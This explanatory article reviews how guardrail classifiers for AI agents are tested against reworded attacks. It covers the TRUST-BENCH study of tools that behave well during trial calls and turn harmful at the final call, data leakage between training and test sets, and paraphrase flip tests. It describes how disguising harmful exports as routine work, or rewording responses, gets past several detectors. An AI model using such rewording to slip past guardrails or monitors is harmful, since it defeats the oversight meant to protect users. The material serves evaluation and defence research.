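# Testing guardrail classifiers on reworded attacks, with training and test data separated by source episode

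## Guardrail classifiers, attacker profiles and data leakage

A guardrail classifier, or detector, is a model that screens items passing through an AI system, such as a user's prompt, text returned by a tool, or an action that an agent (a language model that operates software through tools) is about to take. It gives each item a risk score and blocks the item if the score passes a threshold. Developers train detectors on collections of attacks and harmless items, and usually test them on other items from the same collections.

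A good result on such a test can mislead in two ways. The attacks in a collection tend to share a style, and a detector tuned to that style may miss the same attack when it is reworded to look like ordinary work. The test items may also be close copies of the training items, so the result would partly measure memorization. Researchers check for the first problem by rewriting attacks, and guard against the second by controlling which items go into the training and test sets. Rewriting makes the second problem harder to prevent, because each rewritten attack adds another close copy.

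### From score to verdict

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, describe a detector that is simple enough to follow from end to end. They built it against tools that behave well while an agent tries them out and turn harmful only at the final call. The detector, VISTA-Guard, receives a structured record of three trial calls together with the settings of the final call that the agent proposes. A language model fine-tuned for the job then computes how probable each of two labels is as the continuation of that record, "high risk" or "low risk". The score is the first probability as a share of both:

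r = P(high risk) / (P(high risk) + P(low risk))

The system rejects the call if r reaches a threshold τ and executes it otherwise. In one example from the paper, an agent proposes to export a shared document with change tracking and confirmation switched off, after two of the three trial calls had reported inconsistencies in the file. VISTA-Guard scored the call at 0.562 and rejected it. With a threshold of 0.6, it would have executed the call.

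Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless items, so its errors are measured with two rates. The miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, also called the false-negative rate or, by Yan and colleagues, the accepted malicious rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, also called the false-positive rate or rejected normal rate.

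The share of attacks missed and the share of harmless calls blocked mean little separately, since a detector that blocks everything misses no attacks. Yan and colleagues trained the same language model twice, once on the full record and once on only the settings of the final call. The first version missed 4.6% of attacks and the second 4.5%, but the first blocked 18.8% of harmless calls and the second 89.0%. The benefit of including the trial calls therefore shows up only in the share of harmless calls blocked. A keyword filter in the same study blocked only 1.5% of harmless calls but missed 93.3% of attacks.

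To hold both errors in one figure, the study uses a score called GuardedJoint:

GuardedJoint = max(0, 100 − 2 × miss rate − 1.5 × false-alarm rate)

Blocking everything gives 100 − 150 and allowing everything gives 100 − 200, so both policies are floored at zero. The version with the full record scores 62.6, and the version without the trial calls scores zero. The weights reflect an assumption about how serious each type of error is. Yan and colleagues report that the ranking of their models stays stable when they vary the weight on misses. The top model does stay first, but the second and third change places at the heaviest weight.

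GuardedJoint is calculated from rates, so it doesn't reflect how rare attacks are, which matters a great deal in practice. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, built test sets in which phishing pages (fakes that steal login details) make up between 0.05% and 5% of all web pages, which they consider closer to real browsing. At 0.05%, 10,000 pages include five phishing pages, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would block about 100 legitimate pages to catch at most five phishing pages. Most of what an office agent does is presumably harmless too, so reducing misses may not be worthwhile if it raises the false-alarm rate by a few percentage points.

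### One export in three versions

In an invented example, an agent manages a company's documents, including a supplier price list that several departments share. The agent proposes to export the list to an address outside the company.

| | Overt attack | Attack phrased as routine work | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Export the price list to an outside address | The same | The same |
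| Reason given | To get a copy out before anyone looks | Monthly copy for a partner's records | Monthly copy for a partner's records |
| Review by a colleague | Off | Off | On |
| Correct verdict | Block | Block | Allow |

The first two versions do the same harm by the same means and differ only in the stated reason. If a detector blocks the overt attack but allows the routine one, the wording alone changed the verdict, which is called a label flip. The third version keeps the second's wording but includes the review step that makes the export acceptable. It is a matched control, a harmless item that closely resembles an attack in task and form. A detector that blocks both the second and third versions is probably reacting to exports in general, and one that allows both has not detected the missing review. Comparing the first version with the third is much less informative, because both the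 wording and the review step change.

Suppose a detector scores the overt attack at 0.92, the attack disguised as routine work at 0.31, and the control, a legitimate export, at 0.34. A threshold of 0.5 misses the disguised attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches it but also flags the export. No threshold can catch the disguised attack without flagging the export, because the detector scores the export higher. If the test set didn't include the control, lowering the threshold would seem to fix the problem.

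An attacker profile is one consistent way of carrying out or wording an attack, such as overt or routine. A test by profile reports the miss rate for each profile separately. Profiles can differ in more than wording. When Yan and colleagues rewrote attacks for a second profile, they changed the settings of the final tool call and left the record of the trial calls unchanged.

The paper's benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, has 1,970 episodes and pairs its attacks with matched controls, which keep the task and the outward pattern of the interaction but restore the review, audit or safe mode missing from the attack. Good pairs are hard to make because it is easy to introduce a second difference. In the paper's example for a web-search tool, the control turns cross-checking and citations back on, but it also drops the attack's export setting. A detector could tell these two apart by looking for exports,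 without noticing the missing checks. This is only one pair, and the rest of the benchmark may be more closely matched.

### Leakage and shortcuts

All three versions of the price-list export come from one source episode, the original interaction or task from which someone derived several rows of a dataset. A person can easily see that the three belong together, but a program that shuffles rows and splits them into training and test sets has that information only if someone supplies it.

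Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it should predict, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship is absent from the cases the researchers want to make a claim about, so the measured performance is usually too high. Of the eight types in their taxonomy, the closest to the problem of shared source episodes is non-independence between training and test samples. Their example is a study that aimed to predict gene mutations from tissue images. The claim was about new patients, but different images of the same patient appeared in both training and test data. In tests of guardrail classifiers, the source episode corresponds to the patient.

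Leakage can also come from a feature the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among other inputs, whether the patient took drugs for it. In attack detection, the problem is usually a less obvious shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset without being part of what makes an attack an attack. For example, if every attack in a collection were longer than every control, a detector could do well by measuring length.

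Something similar appears in TRUST-BENCH. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of each episode and measured which summaries it relied on. The length of the final call's settings accounted for 69% of the importance, and the number of settings for another 15%. Neither has any obvious connection with harm. Even the best classifier trained on such summaries missed 43.8% of attacks and blocked 36.3% of harmless calls, so the shortcut was of limited use. Still, length carries some information about the label, even though the benchmark's makers tried to prevent this. Human checking also left some doubt about giveaway cues. Two auditors reviewed 1,753 candidate pairs and agreed in 98.0% of cases on whether the pair of tools was reasonable, but in only 87.8% on whether the pair was minimal and free of such cues. The team repaired or dropped the pairs that the auditors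 flagged.

Test data can also leak through the choice of threshold. A team that looks at the test scores before choosing τ can pick 0.55 over 0.6 and catch the document export that scored 0.562. The result then depends on a choice that nobody could have made in advance. Yan and colleagues avoid this by choosing τ on training data only, as part of cross-validation. In this procedure, researchers divide the data into equal parts, or folds (five in this study), train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. The average over folds uses all the data, and the spread shows how much the result depends on how the data happened to be divided. The spread was wide for the strongest version of VISTA-Guard, which averaged 84.2 on GuardedJoint but ranged from 60.8 to a perfect 100 on single folds.

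Evidence from political science suggests that leakage can inflate some detectors' scores more than others', which could change their ranking. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies claiming that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every such study in their review contained leakage, and once they corrected it, the complex models had no substantial advantage. Models with more capacity may be better at exploiting leaked information, so leakage could also distort comparisons between a large neural detector and a simple one.

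### Earlier work on disguise and on leakage

Attackers disguised their work as normal behaviour long before there were language models. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied security software that monitors programs' requests to the operating system and flags unfamiliar sequences. They showed that an intruder can often make a harmful sequence look familiar, which they called a mimicry attack, and modified an existing exploit so that one such system did not detect it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied junk mail, whose senders had learned to add innocent words to get past filters. They modelled detection as a game in which the sender alters only the malicious messages, tries to produce false negatives, and avoids changes that would stop the message from selling anything. Kaufman, Rosset and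 Perlich later gave leakage a general treatment in *Leakage in Data Mining*, describing it as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), adds that earlier literature had largely left the idea unexplored. By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had listed 294 affected papers in 17 fields, which they regard as a lower bound. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024, and its entry for computer security records pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers reviewed.

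### Why rewording creates near-copies

The two lines of work meet in stress tests. To test whether a detector depends on wording, a researcher rewrites each attack in one or more other profiles, which adds rows to the dataset but no new source episodes. In an early stress test of their own, Yan and colleagues turned 100 episodes into 1,000 rows by replaying each episode under two profiles with five defences. The harmless episodes kept the same final call under both profiles.

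A random split of such data usually puts versions of the same attack in both the training and test sets. With five folds and two versions of each attack, about 80% of test attacks have a sibling in the training data. With four versions the share is above 99%, because a test attack has no sibling in the training data only if all three siblings land in the test fold with it. Adding versions to make the stress test more thorough therefore makes the test set less independent. Kapoor and Narayanan list a similar mistake among their types of leakage, in which researchers enlarge a dataset with generated examples before splitting it, so the test set contains examples derived from the training data.

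In the price-list example, a random split might put the overt attack in the training data and the routine version in the test. Both mention the same file, departments and outside address. A detector that has learned to associate the price list with attacks will block the routine version, and the researcher will record that it withstands rewording. If the matched control lands in the test instead, the same detector will block a harmless export and its score will drop. In both cases the decision depends on a file name rather than on whether the export was reviewed, which is what the test was meant to measure.

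Whether reworded versions of a test attack in the training data count as leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for claims about a population with the same dependence. A company might, for instance, expect known attacks to return in new wording and want to know how well its detector will handle them. Training on one version and testing on another is a fair test for that company. But the result is not evidence about attacks on other tasks with other files, which readers will normally assume a reported miss rate covers.

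For the wider claim, the researcher has to keep all rows that descend from one source (a base group) together in either the training or the test data, which is called a grouped split. This requires knowing which rows are related. Dalton and colleagues usually could not know, because many phishing sites come from the same ready-made kits and the team could rarely tell from a page which kit had produced it. They instead discarded test pages that looked too much like a training page. People who rewrite attacks themselves can record the parent of each row when they create it.

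## The same agent attack under two attacker profiles

Yan and colleagues rewrote agent attacks for a second attacker profile and recorded which original each rewrite came from, so they could run the same detectors on both versions and compare the results. They describe this as an auxiliary stress test and don't base their main claims on it. The test is small, but some detectors' miss rates rose steeply, though another result in the paper points the opposite way.

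### A tool that turns harmful at the final call

The attacks in TRUST-BENCH come from a compromised tool, not a malicious user. The tool gives plausible results in the three trial calls, and the final call does harm only if its settings match a hidden condition. Yan and colleagues call this cognitive poisoning, because the agent learns to trust the tool during the trial calls. A detector that searches tool descriptions and outputs for suspicious instructions may find none.

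Other researchers have studied tools that behave well at first and then attack the agent. One test server in *MCPShield* (2026) offers weather forecasts over the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and switches to malicious tools at a random point, for example between the fifth and the fifteenth call. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a later benchmark, uses servers that are benign during a trust-building phase and then become malicious. The switch depends on timing in both cases, but in TRUST-BENCH it also depends on the final call, so a detector has to judge the trial record and the final call together.

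Yan and colleagues chose three trial calls after checking how much GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, could infer from the trial record alone. They tested it on 85 attacks and 85 harmless episodes. After one or two trial calls, the model allowed everything. After three, it blocked 48 of the attacks but also 25 of the harmless episodes. Longer trials gave better results but cost more.

To build an episode, the team starts from a task in an existing agent benchmark and records the type of tool, the assets at stake and the safety rules that should hold. A generator then picks one of six kinds of compromise and sets the hidden condition. The compromised tool might widen the scope of an action, redirect it to someone else, bypass an audit, alter a data field, misuse saved state or add a hidden side effect. A defending agent makes the three trial calls, and the finished episode contains their results,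 one proposed final call, and a label of execute or reject. Each episode is paired with a matched control.

In the audit of candidate pairs, both auditors kept 1,496, both rejected 164, and they disagreed about 93, so they agreed on 94.7% of pairs. Because each auditor kept nearly nine pairs in ten, they would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.749. The auditors agreed in 93.2% of cases on whether the attack was a valid hidden-trigger compromise, and in 92.5% on whether the label was correct. These figures describe the candidates before repair. The team had the repaired pairs audited again, so the final benchmark should be cleaner.

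The controls may still differ from the attacks in a way the team did not intend. In the paper's sample input, a harmless navigation tool drops its connection once during the trial calls, which Yan and colleagues describe as a natural imperfection. By contrast, the matched attack's trial record has no warnings, which they call "too clean". The training data seem to share this pattern. One of the detector's inputs is a summary of risk in the trial record, with weights that reflect associations in the training data. Warnings have a negative weight, so more of them lower the risk estimate. Yet the team counts repeated warnings as evidence of the attack in the document export that VISTA-Guard rejected at 0.562.

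If attacks in the benchmark usually have smoother trial records than their controls, a detector can score well partly by learning how the generator writes attacks. Real compromised tools may not produce such smooth records. The stress test can't reveal this problem because it changes only the final call, not the trial records.

### One hundred episodes replayed twice

Of the 100 episodes in the stress test, 46 are attacks and 54 are harmless. Under the *orig* profile, every episode keeps its original final call. The *redcode_style* profile differs only in the settings of each attack's final call, which a language model rewrote to look more like ordinary business. The model received information about the task and the attack but not about the detectors, so it did not tune the rewrites against them.

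The team first replayed the episodes against five defences. It then used the replay records to train and test a sixth, an early version of VISTA-Guard that the paper calls a grouped risk model, with both versions of an episode always in the same fold. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Defence | Original attacks missed (of 46) | Rewritten attacks missed (of 46) | Harmless episodes blocked (of 54), original / rewritten profile |
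|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark direct | 1 | 37 | 25 / 25 |
| ToolShield | 5 | 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Earlier static version of VISTA-Guard | 11 | 21 | 0 / 0 |
| BlueCodeAgent | 15 | 30 | 0 / 1 |
| Prior exploration baseline | 46 | 46 | 0 / 0 |
| Grouped risk model (trained) | 2 | 8 | 1 / 1 |

Every defence except the exploration baseline, which allowed everything, missed more attacks after the rewrite. MCPMark direct changed most. On the original attacks it looked like the most sensitive detector, though it also blocked almost half of the harmless episodes. On the rewritten attacks it blocked 9 of 46 (20%) but still blocked 46% of the harmless episodes, so it was more likely to block a harmless episode than an attack.

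BlueCodeAgent's one extra false alarm indicates how noisy the results are. The harmless episodes were the same under both profiles, so rewriting can't have caused it. Other differences of one episode in the table may also be noise.

The ToolShield row reports results for an adaptation of the published method, which is not itself a detector. According to *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), ToolShield explores tools in advance, distils safety lessons about each one, and places those lessons in the agent's context as fixed guidelines. Yan and colleagues describe their adaptation as built-in rules that look for dangerous patterns in tool calls. The adaptation's results also depend heavily on the setup. It missed 5 of 46 original attacks in the stress test, but it missed every attack in the paper's main comparison, where the team had changed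 its input.

The paper also gives each defence a single score, defined as:

BalancedUtility = 100 − ½ × (miss rate + false-alarm rate)

The printed scores follow from this formula for every defence except MCPMark direct. Its error rates give 75.8 on the original attacks and 36.6 on the rewritten ones, but the paper prints 64.5 and 25.3. Both printed scores are 11.3 points too low, so the drop between profiles is 39.1 points either way. Similarly, a table about random noise in the detector's inputs gives a baseline of 67.6, but every listed loss implies 77.8. The cause isn't clear, but some figures in the appendices may come from different versions of the experiments. The counts of missed attacks are safer to rely on.

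### How much 46 attacks can settle

Yan and colleagues note that the grouped risk model scored higher than ToolShield on both profiles. On the rewritten attacks, it scored 90.4 to ToolShield's 89.1, with 8 misses to ToolShield's 10. With only 46 attacks, this difference is very weak evidence about which detector is better.

A confidence interval shows the range of underlying miss rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For k misses among n attacks, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

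(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 9% to 31% for 8 misses out of 46, and from about 12% to 36% for 10 out of 46. The two ranges largely overlap.

Overlapping intervals are a rough test here, because both detectors classified the same 46 attacks. A more precise test uses only the attacks on which they disagreed and checks whether those disagreements favour one detector more than coin tosses would. The paper doesn't list verdicts for each episode, but the totals limit the possibilities. The most lopsided split that fits the totals of 8 and 10 is two disagreements, both in favour of the trained model. Two coin tosses match half of the time, so no arrangement of the misses would make the difference convincing.

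The same reasoning applies to each detector's change between profiles. MCPMark direct went from 1 miss to 37 and BlueCodeAgent from 15 to 30, and both increases are larger than chance would plausibly produce, however the misses overlap. ToolShield's increase from 5 to 10 is less certain. Even if only five verdicts changed, all for the worse, coin tosses would produce a split that uneven 1 time in 16. If six of the trained model's verdicts changed, all for the worse, the figure would be 1 in 32. If seven changed for the worse and one for the better, it would be about 1 in 14.

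The stress test is therefore good evidence that this rewrite defeated some of the defences, but weak evidence about how the better defences compare. The trained model also had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because its training folds contained other attacks by the same rewriter.

### Rewritten attacks that were easier to catch

Elsewhere in the paper, Yan and colleagues report the reverse effect for a later VISTA-Guard detector, built on the open language model Qwen3-8B. It missed 23.1% of the original attacks but only 1.0% of the rewritten ones. Its false-alarm rate was 9.2% for the original attacker profile and 11.1% for the rewritten one.

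The difference is probably too large to be chance. The paper doesn't report how many attacks each percentage covers, but a second breakdown of the same detector's results, by type of compromise, shows 23 misses in 192 attacks. That is 12.0%, the same rate an equal mix of the two profiles would give. If both breakdowns cover the same attacks, each profile has about 96, with about 22 misses among the originals and one among the rewritten versions. The Wilson intervals for the miss rates would then be roughly 16–32% and 0–6%.

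Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewriting "introduces detectable structural signatures" in the settings of the final call, even though it makes the call look more plausible. If so, the detector is recognizing patterns typical of the rewriter. Their method of rewriting attacks in the stress test gives this explanation considerable support, assuming the later data came from the same process.

The rewriter had to return its answer in a structured format. Whenever the answer was malformed, a program kept the original final call and added the same three flags, which relax the checking of results. Two of these flags also appear in the paper's example of an attack from the main benchmark. The detector receives the individual settings as input, along with a count of the settings that disable checks, so it could easily learn to react to the flags. The flags also make the call longer, which is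 itself a cue in TRUST-BENCH.

Only attacks went through the rewriter, so in data made this way, text in the rewriter's style is always labeled an attack. A detector trained on this data could block every rewritten attack by recognizing that style, without learning anything about harm. Its false-alarm rate would not reveal the problem, because no harmless episode has that style.

But a disabled check is more than a matter of style, because the controls in TRUST-BENCH differ from the attacks precisely in having review, audit or safe mode restored. If the rewriter switched off more checks, it may have made the attacks more clearly dangerous, and the detector may have blocked them for a good reason. This explanation and the signature explanation predict the same miss rates. A harmless call processed by the same rewriter, with the necessary checks left in place, would distinguish them. The detector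 would block that call if it relies on the signature, but not if it responds to missing checks.

The stress test also counts against a simple version of the signature explanation. The grouped risk model had other rewritten attacks in its training data, yet it missed more of the rewritten attacks than of the originals. Perhaps the early model had too little data to learn the pattern, or perhaps fewer attacks in that run went through the fallback. The paper doesn't say how often the fallback was used. An easy check would be to compare miss rates for attacks with and without the fallback. If the detector caught almost all of the fallback attacks but missed many of the others, the added flags would be the likely cause.

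The breakdown may not compare two versions of the same episodes. If the harmless episodes were identical under both profiles, as in the stress test, one detector should give them the same verdicts and the two false-alarm rates should match, but they are 9.2% and 11.1%. In the paper's main comparison, the Qwen3-8B detector blocked 11.6% of harmless calls. That is higher than both rates, so no mix of the two groups could average to it, and the breakdown probably comes from a different run or a different set of episodes. Some of the gap in miss rates could then come from differences between the attacks in each group.

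### Rewriting harmless calls as well

A test that rewrites only attacks can't distinguish a detector that recognizes them from one that blocks anything in an unfamiliar form. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, avoid this problem by changing the form of both harmful and harmless calls. They took recorded agent steps from two public benchmarks and wrote each proposed action in several forms, including a line of Python and a shell command (text typed into a terminal). The Python and shell versions kept the user's request, the earlier steps and the agent's stated reasoning unchanged.

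They also ran two placebo versions, which should not change any verdict. One adds a space after the action, and the other adds an extra tool definition without changing the action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads, the added space alone changed 3.4% of the verdicts of TS-Guard, a detector built for tool calls. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore subtract the rate of placebo changes before attributing changed verdicts to the new form.

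The results for the shell form on AgentDojo, in percentage points, show what a test of attacks alone would have missed:

| Detector | Change in share of attacks caught | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | +34.9 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 0.0 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | +6.2 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | +6.6 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |

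When the calls became shell commands, Safiron, ShieldAgent and TS-Guard caught more attacks, and none of the other detectors caught fewer. But four of the five specialized detectors also became much less usable because they raised more false alarms. TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, with 196 of 868 harmless steps newly blocked. The Qwen3-8B result may have a similar explanation, since rewritten attacks were easier to catch but no harmless episodes were rewritten for comparison.

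The parallel has limits. A shell command changes an attack's format but doesn't disguise it as routine work. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron judge whole interactions or plans, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single steps, and all three had high error rates before any rewriting. The results for StepGuard, which comes from the same group as TS-Guard, hardly changed after rewriting. Its training data pair different actions in the same context, which may have helped, but the study tested only five specialized detectors, too few to establish the reason.

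The same precaution applies to training data. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) put both harmful and harmless prompts inside jailbreak templates (standard texts meant to stop a model from refusing) so that their detector could not just learn to react to the template.

For TRUST-BENCH, this would mean sending each control through the same rewriter as its attack, with the same fallback, while keeping the control's review or audit step. In the price-list example, the attack and the legitimate export would both be reworded and would differ only in that the attack lacks the review. A detector could no longer distinguish them by the rewriter's style.

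### Keeping one rewriter out of training

Rewriting both attacks and benign examples prevents the use of a rewriter from indicating the label, but a detector can still overfit to the way one rewriter words attacks. A low miss rate may then hold only for attacks worded that way.

Language models leave recognizable traces even when they write about the same subject. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, collected passages on financial risk from seven models and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. The classifier identified which model wrote a passage with 98.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings.

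Training on rewritten passages recovered much of the lost accuracy. A related classifier, trained on all four kinds of rewriting, identified the original source with 99.3% to 99.8% accuracy. Armstrong then left each kind out of training in turn and tested on it. Accuracy averaged 95.7%, but was only 83.4% on the style rewrite. Testing only on familiar kinds of rewriting would therefore have overstated the classifier's accuracy on new ones.

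These results concern authorship in financial prose. Tool-call settings are shorter and give a classifier fewer words to work with, though a fixed set of flags is an easier cue than any habit of phrasing. The experiment still shows why a test should include a rewriter that is absent from training.

In *LatentTriad*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for a problem closer to agent attacks. Their detector examines the internal state of a language model after the model has read a task and an add-on package for agents, but before it acts. For a controlled test, they wrote 800 combinations of task and operation as plain language, Python, structured data or a mixture. The same operation could be allowed under one task and forbidden under another. A classifier based on length did little better than chance, so these data lack the shortcut found in TRUST-BENCH.

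Yu and colleagues measured how often the detector gave a forbidden operation a higher risk score than an allowed one. With all forms in training, this figure was at least 98.9% for each of three language models. When they left the tested form out of training and also used new subject areas, it ranged from 90.1% to 100%. The detector still usually scored the forbidden operation higher, but testing only on forms seen in training would have missed the weaker results.

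The TRUST-BENCH stress test used one rewriter and one fallback, and the training data included output from both. A stronger test would use several rewriters, train on the output of all but one, and test on the output of the one left out. If a detector caught nearly all attacks from the familiar rewriters but far fewer from the new one, its good result would depend on the familiar rewriters' signatures. Repeating the test with each rewriter left out in turn would help, because one of them may produce attacks that are easier to catch.

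### Checking that the rewritten action still does harm

Rewriting an attack can also make it harmless. The rewriter in the stress test changed the settings of the final call, which determine what the call does. A change meant to make the call look ordinary could restore a safeguard or remove the condition that triggers the tool's harmful behavior. A detector would be right to allow such a call, but the test would count that as a miss.

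Yan and colleagues don't report checking, by program or by human review, whether the rewritten calls in the stress test still did harm. Their two-person audit covered candidate pairs for the main benchmark. A program should be able to do a partial check by comparing each rewritten call with the harm-triggering condition specified for the benchmark's final actions. Attacks that went through the fallback probably still did harm, since the original call stayed intact, but the rest are less certain. If some of the 37 attacks that MCPMark direct allowed were no longer harmful, its real miss rate is lower than 80%.

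Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a program to produce the Python and shell rewrites, then converted each one back into a tool name and arguments. They accepted a rewrite only if the result was identical to the original, and all 6,764 steps that they could convert passed. Because the action had not changed, its label still applied.

This was harder when a language model did the writing. For one more form, Gemini 3.8 Flash described each action in a sentence. The team wanted sentences for the same 1,938 steps as in the main comparison and obtained 1,921 that passed automatic filters. A second model recovered the exact action from 1,745 of them. Another model reviewed 185 sentences on which a judging model had failed. It accepted 183, mostly because the judge had made a trivial mistake such as including a full stop in a value, and rejected one, which described a tool that did not exist. The team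 relied on that review instead of reading the sentences themselves.

Recovering the original action validates a rewrite only if the rewrite was meant to leave the action unchanged. If the rewriter may alter the settings, as in TRUST-BENCH, someone has to judge the harm again, ideally by running the call in a safe environment and otherwise by reading it. A model can do part of this, but its judgments need checking. For *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a system that attacks coding agents automatically, people checked cases where a model had judged the generated code malicious. Most contained fairly complete malicious code, but the model had also flagged fragments and abstract outlines that implemented nothing.

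## Paraphrase tests on prompts

A rewriter that is allowed to change an action's settings can accidentally remove the harm. A paraphrase test reduces that risk by changing only the wording. The researcher takes one text that a detector would screen, produces other versions with the same meaning, and runs the detector on all of them. The verdict should stay the same, so any change counts as a label flip. Nobody has to judge whether the text is harmful, so the test is easy to run on thousands of items. But without that judgment, a flip shows only that one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the wrong one may be the verdict on the original text.

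### Two ways to count flips

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, compare each original with one altered version. If g(x) is the verdict on the original and g(x′) the verdict on the altered version, then over N items:

flip rate = (number of items with g(x) ≠ g(x′)) / N

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, make several paraphrases of each original and count the original as flipped if at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict. The share of flipped originals grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of a flip, one paraphrase would flip 5% of originals, and ten would flip 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Paraphrases of the same text aren't independent, so the rate grows more slowly in practice, but rates measured with different numbers of paraphrases still aren't comparable. Counting any flip does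 suit tests against an attacker who can keep rewording a prompt until one version gets through.

A change in average accuracy can't replace either count. *Say It Another Way* (2025), an audit of general language models, compared answers to original and paraphrased questions with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change differs from zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models could change their answers without a significant result, because the changes went in both directions. Similarly, a detector that misses 20 of 100 attacks both before and after they are reworded may miss a different 20 each time.

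### Six detectors and reworded responses

Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased a language model's responses, since many detectors screen responses as well as prompts. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language, and used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer the prompts and paraphrase the answers. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 (from Meta), Granite Guardian 3.1 (IBM) and ShieldGemma (Google). In this study, the score is the probability that a response is safe, and responses scoring below 0.5 are blocked.

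They sorted the responses by the score of the original version. The confidently unsafe bin covers scores up to 0.25, and the confidently safe bin covers scores from 0.75. The figures are the share of originals with at least one flipped paraphrase:

| Detector | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
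| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Rewording could apparently get half of the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently rejected past it, but the paper's percentages suggest that the unsafe bins were tiny. The paper doesn't give the number of responses in each bin. In a second breakdown, split at 0.5, the flip rate among responses that Llama Guard 3 8B scored as unsafe is 59.09%. That is 13 of 22, or a multiple such as 26 of 44, and no other count below several hundred gives the same figure. The other five detectors' rates also match fractions with denominators between 11 and 59, which would be unlikely if the groups held hundreds of responses.

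If the group held 22 responses, at most 18 of them were in the confidently unsafe bin. That bin had a 50% flip rate, so a larger bin would leave too few responses outside it to bring the total to 13 flips. Nine flips in 18 responses give a Wilson interval of 29% to 71%.

The safe bins were far larger. A flip rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 responses, because one flip among fewer would give a higher rate. If all six detectors scored the same responses, 0.25% of Llama Guard 3 8B's safe bin is at least four flips. The contrast between 50% and 0.25% could therefore come from about nine flips in one bin and four or more in the other.

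Few responses in these data had an unsafe score, and some of those scores may have been false alarms. When a paraphrase changes a false alarm to a safe score, it corrects an error. The paraphrase sets have no labels, so the 50% figure does not separate these corrections from attacks that rewording would get past the classifier.

Individual scores could still change drastically for no good reason. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked a set of refusals by hand, and Llama Guard 3 8B gave each one an average safety score of about 0.96 or more across prompts. But after one prompt, the score for a refusal that suggested changing the subject differed from the reference refusal's score by 0.99, nearly the full range of the scale.

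### How similar the paraphrases were

The automatic paraphrases are less certain to have kept the original meaning, because the model that wrote them also judged them. Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% were near-equivalent by the human ratings. Accepting only verdicts with at least 98% confidence raised this to 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The paper's main text gives precision as over 90%, while its appendix describes the confidence cut-off as optional.

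The 64% probably understates the quality of the paraphrases. Only a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were equivalent, whereas most paraphrases written on request should be. If 80% of the candidates were good and the judge made errors at the same rates, 96% of those it accepted would be good. But bad paraphrases are usually close in meaning to the original, which makes them harder to reject than unrelated sentences. An at-least-one count is also very sensitive to bad paraphrases. With ten paraphrases per response and 4% of them bad, about a third of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase.

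One of the paper's examples rewords an order to let nobody in as advice to prevent unauthorized access. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the original a safety score of 0.21 and the reworded version 0.90. The higher score may be right, because the new wording no longer excludes everyone.

The test needs versions that deserve the same verdict, but they don't always have to mean exactly the same thing. In another example, a plain refusal to answer scored 0.98, while a refusal to take part in unsafe conversations scored 0.41. The two sentences differ slightly in meaning, but no sensible policy would block either.

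### Training a detector to be consistent

*When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, an earlier workshop paper by Pinneri and Louizos, offered the paraphrase test only as a diagnostic. *Guarding the Meaning* adds a remedy that trains the detector on the same kind of paraphrase sets. The method first scores every set with the untrained detector and filters the sets by how much their scores vary. It then computes one target score for each remaining set, which all the versions in that set should receive.

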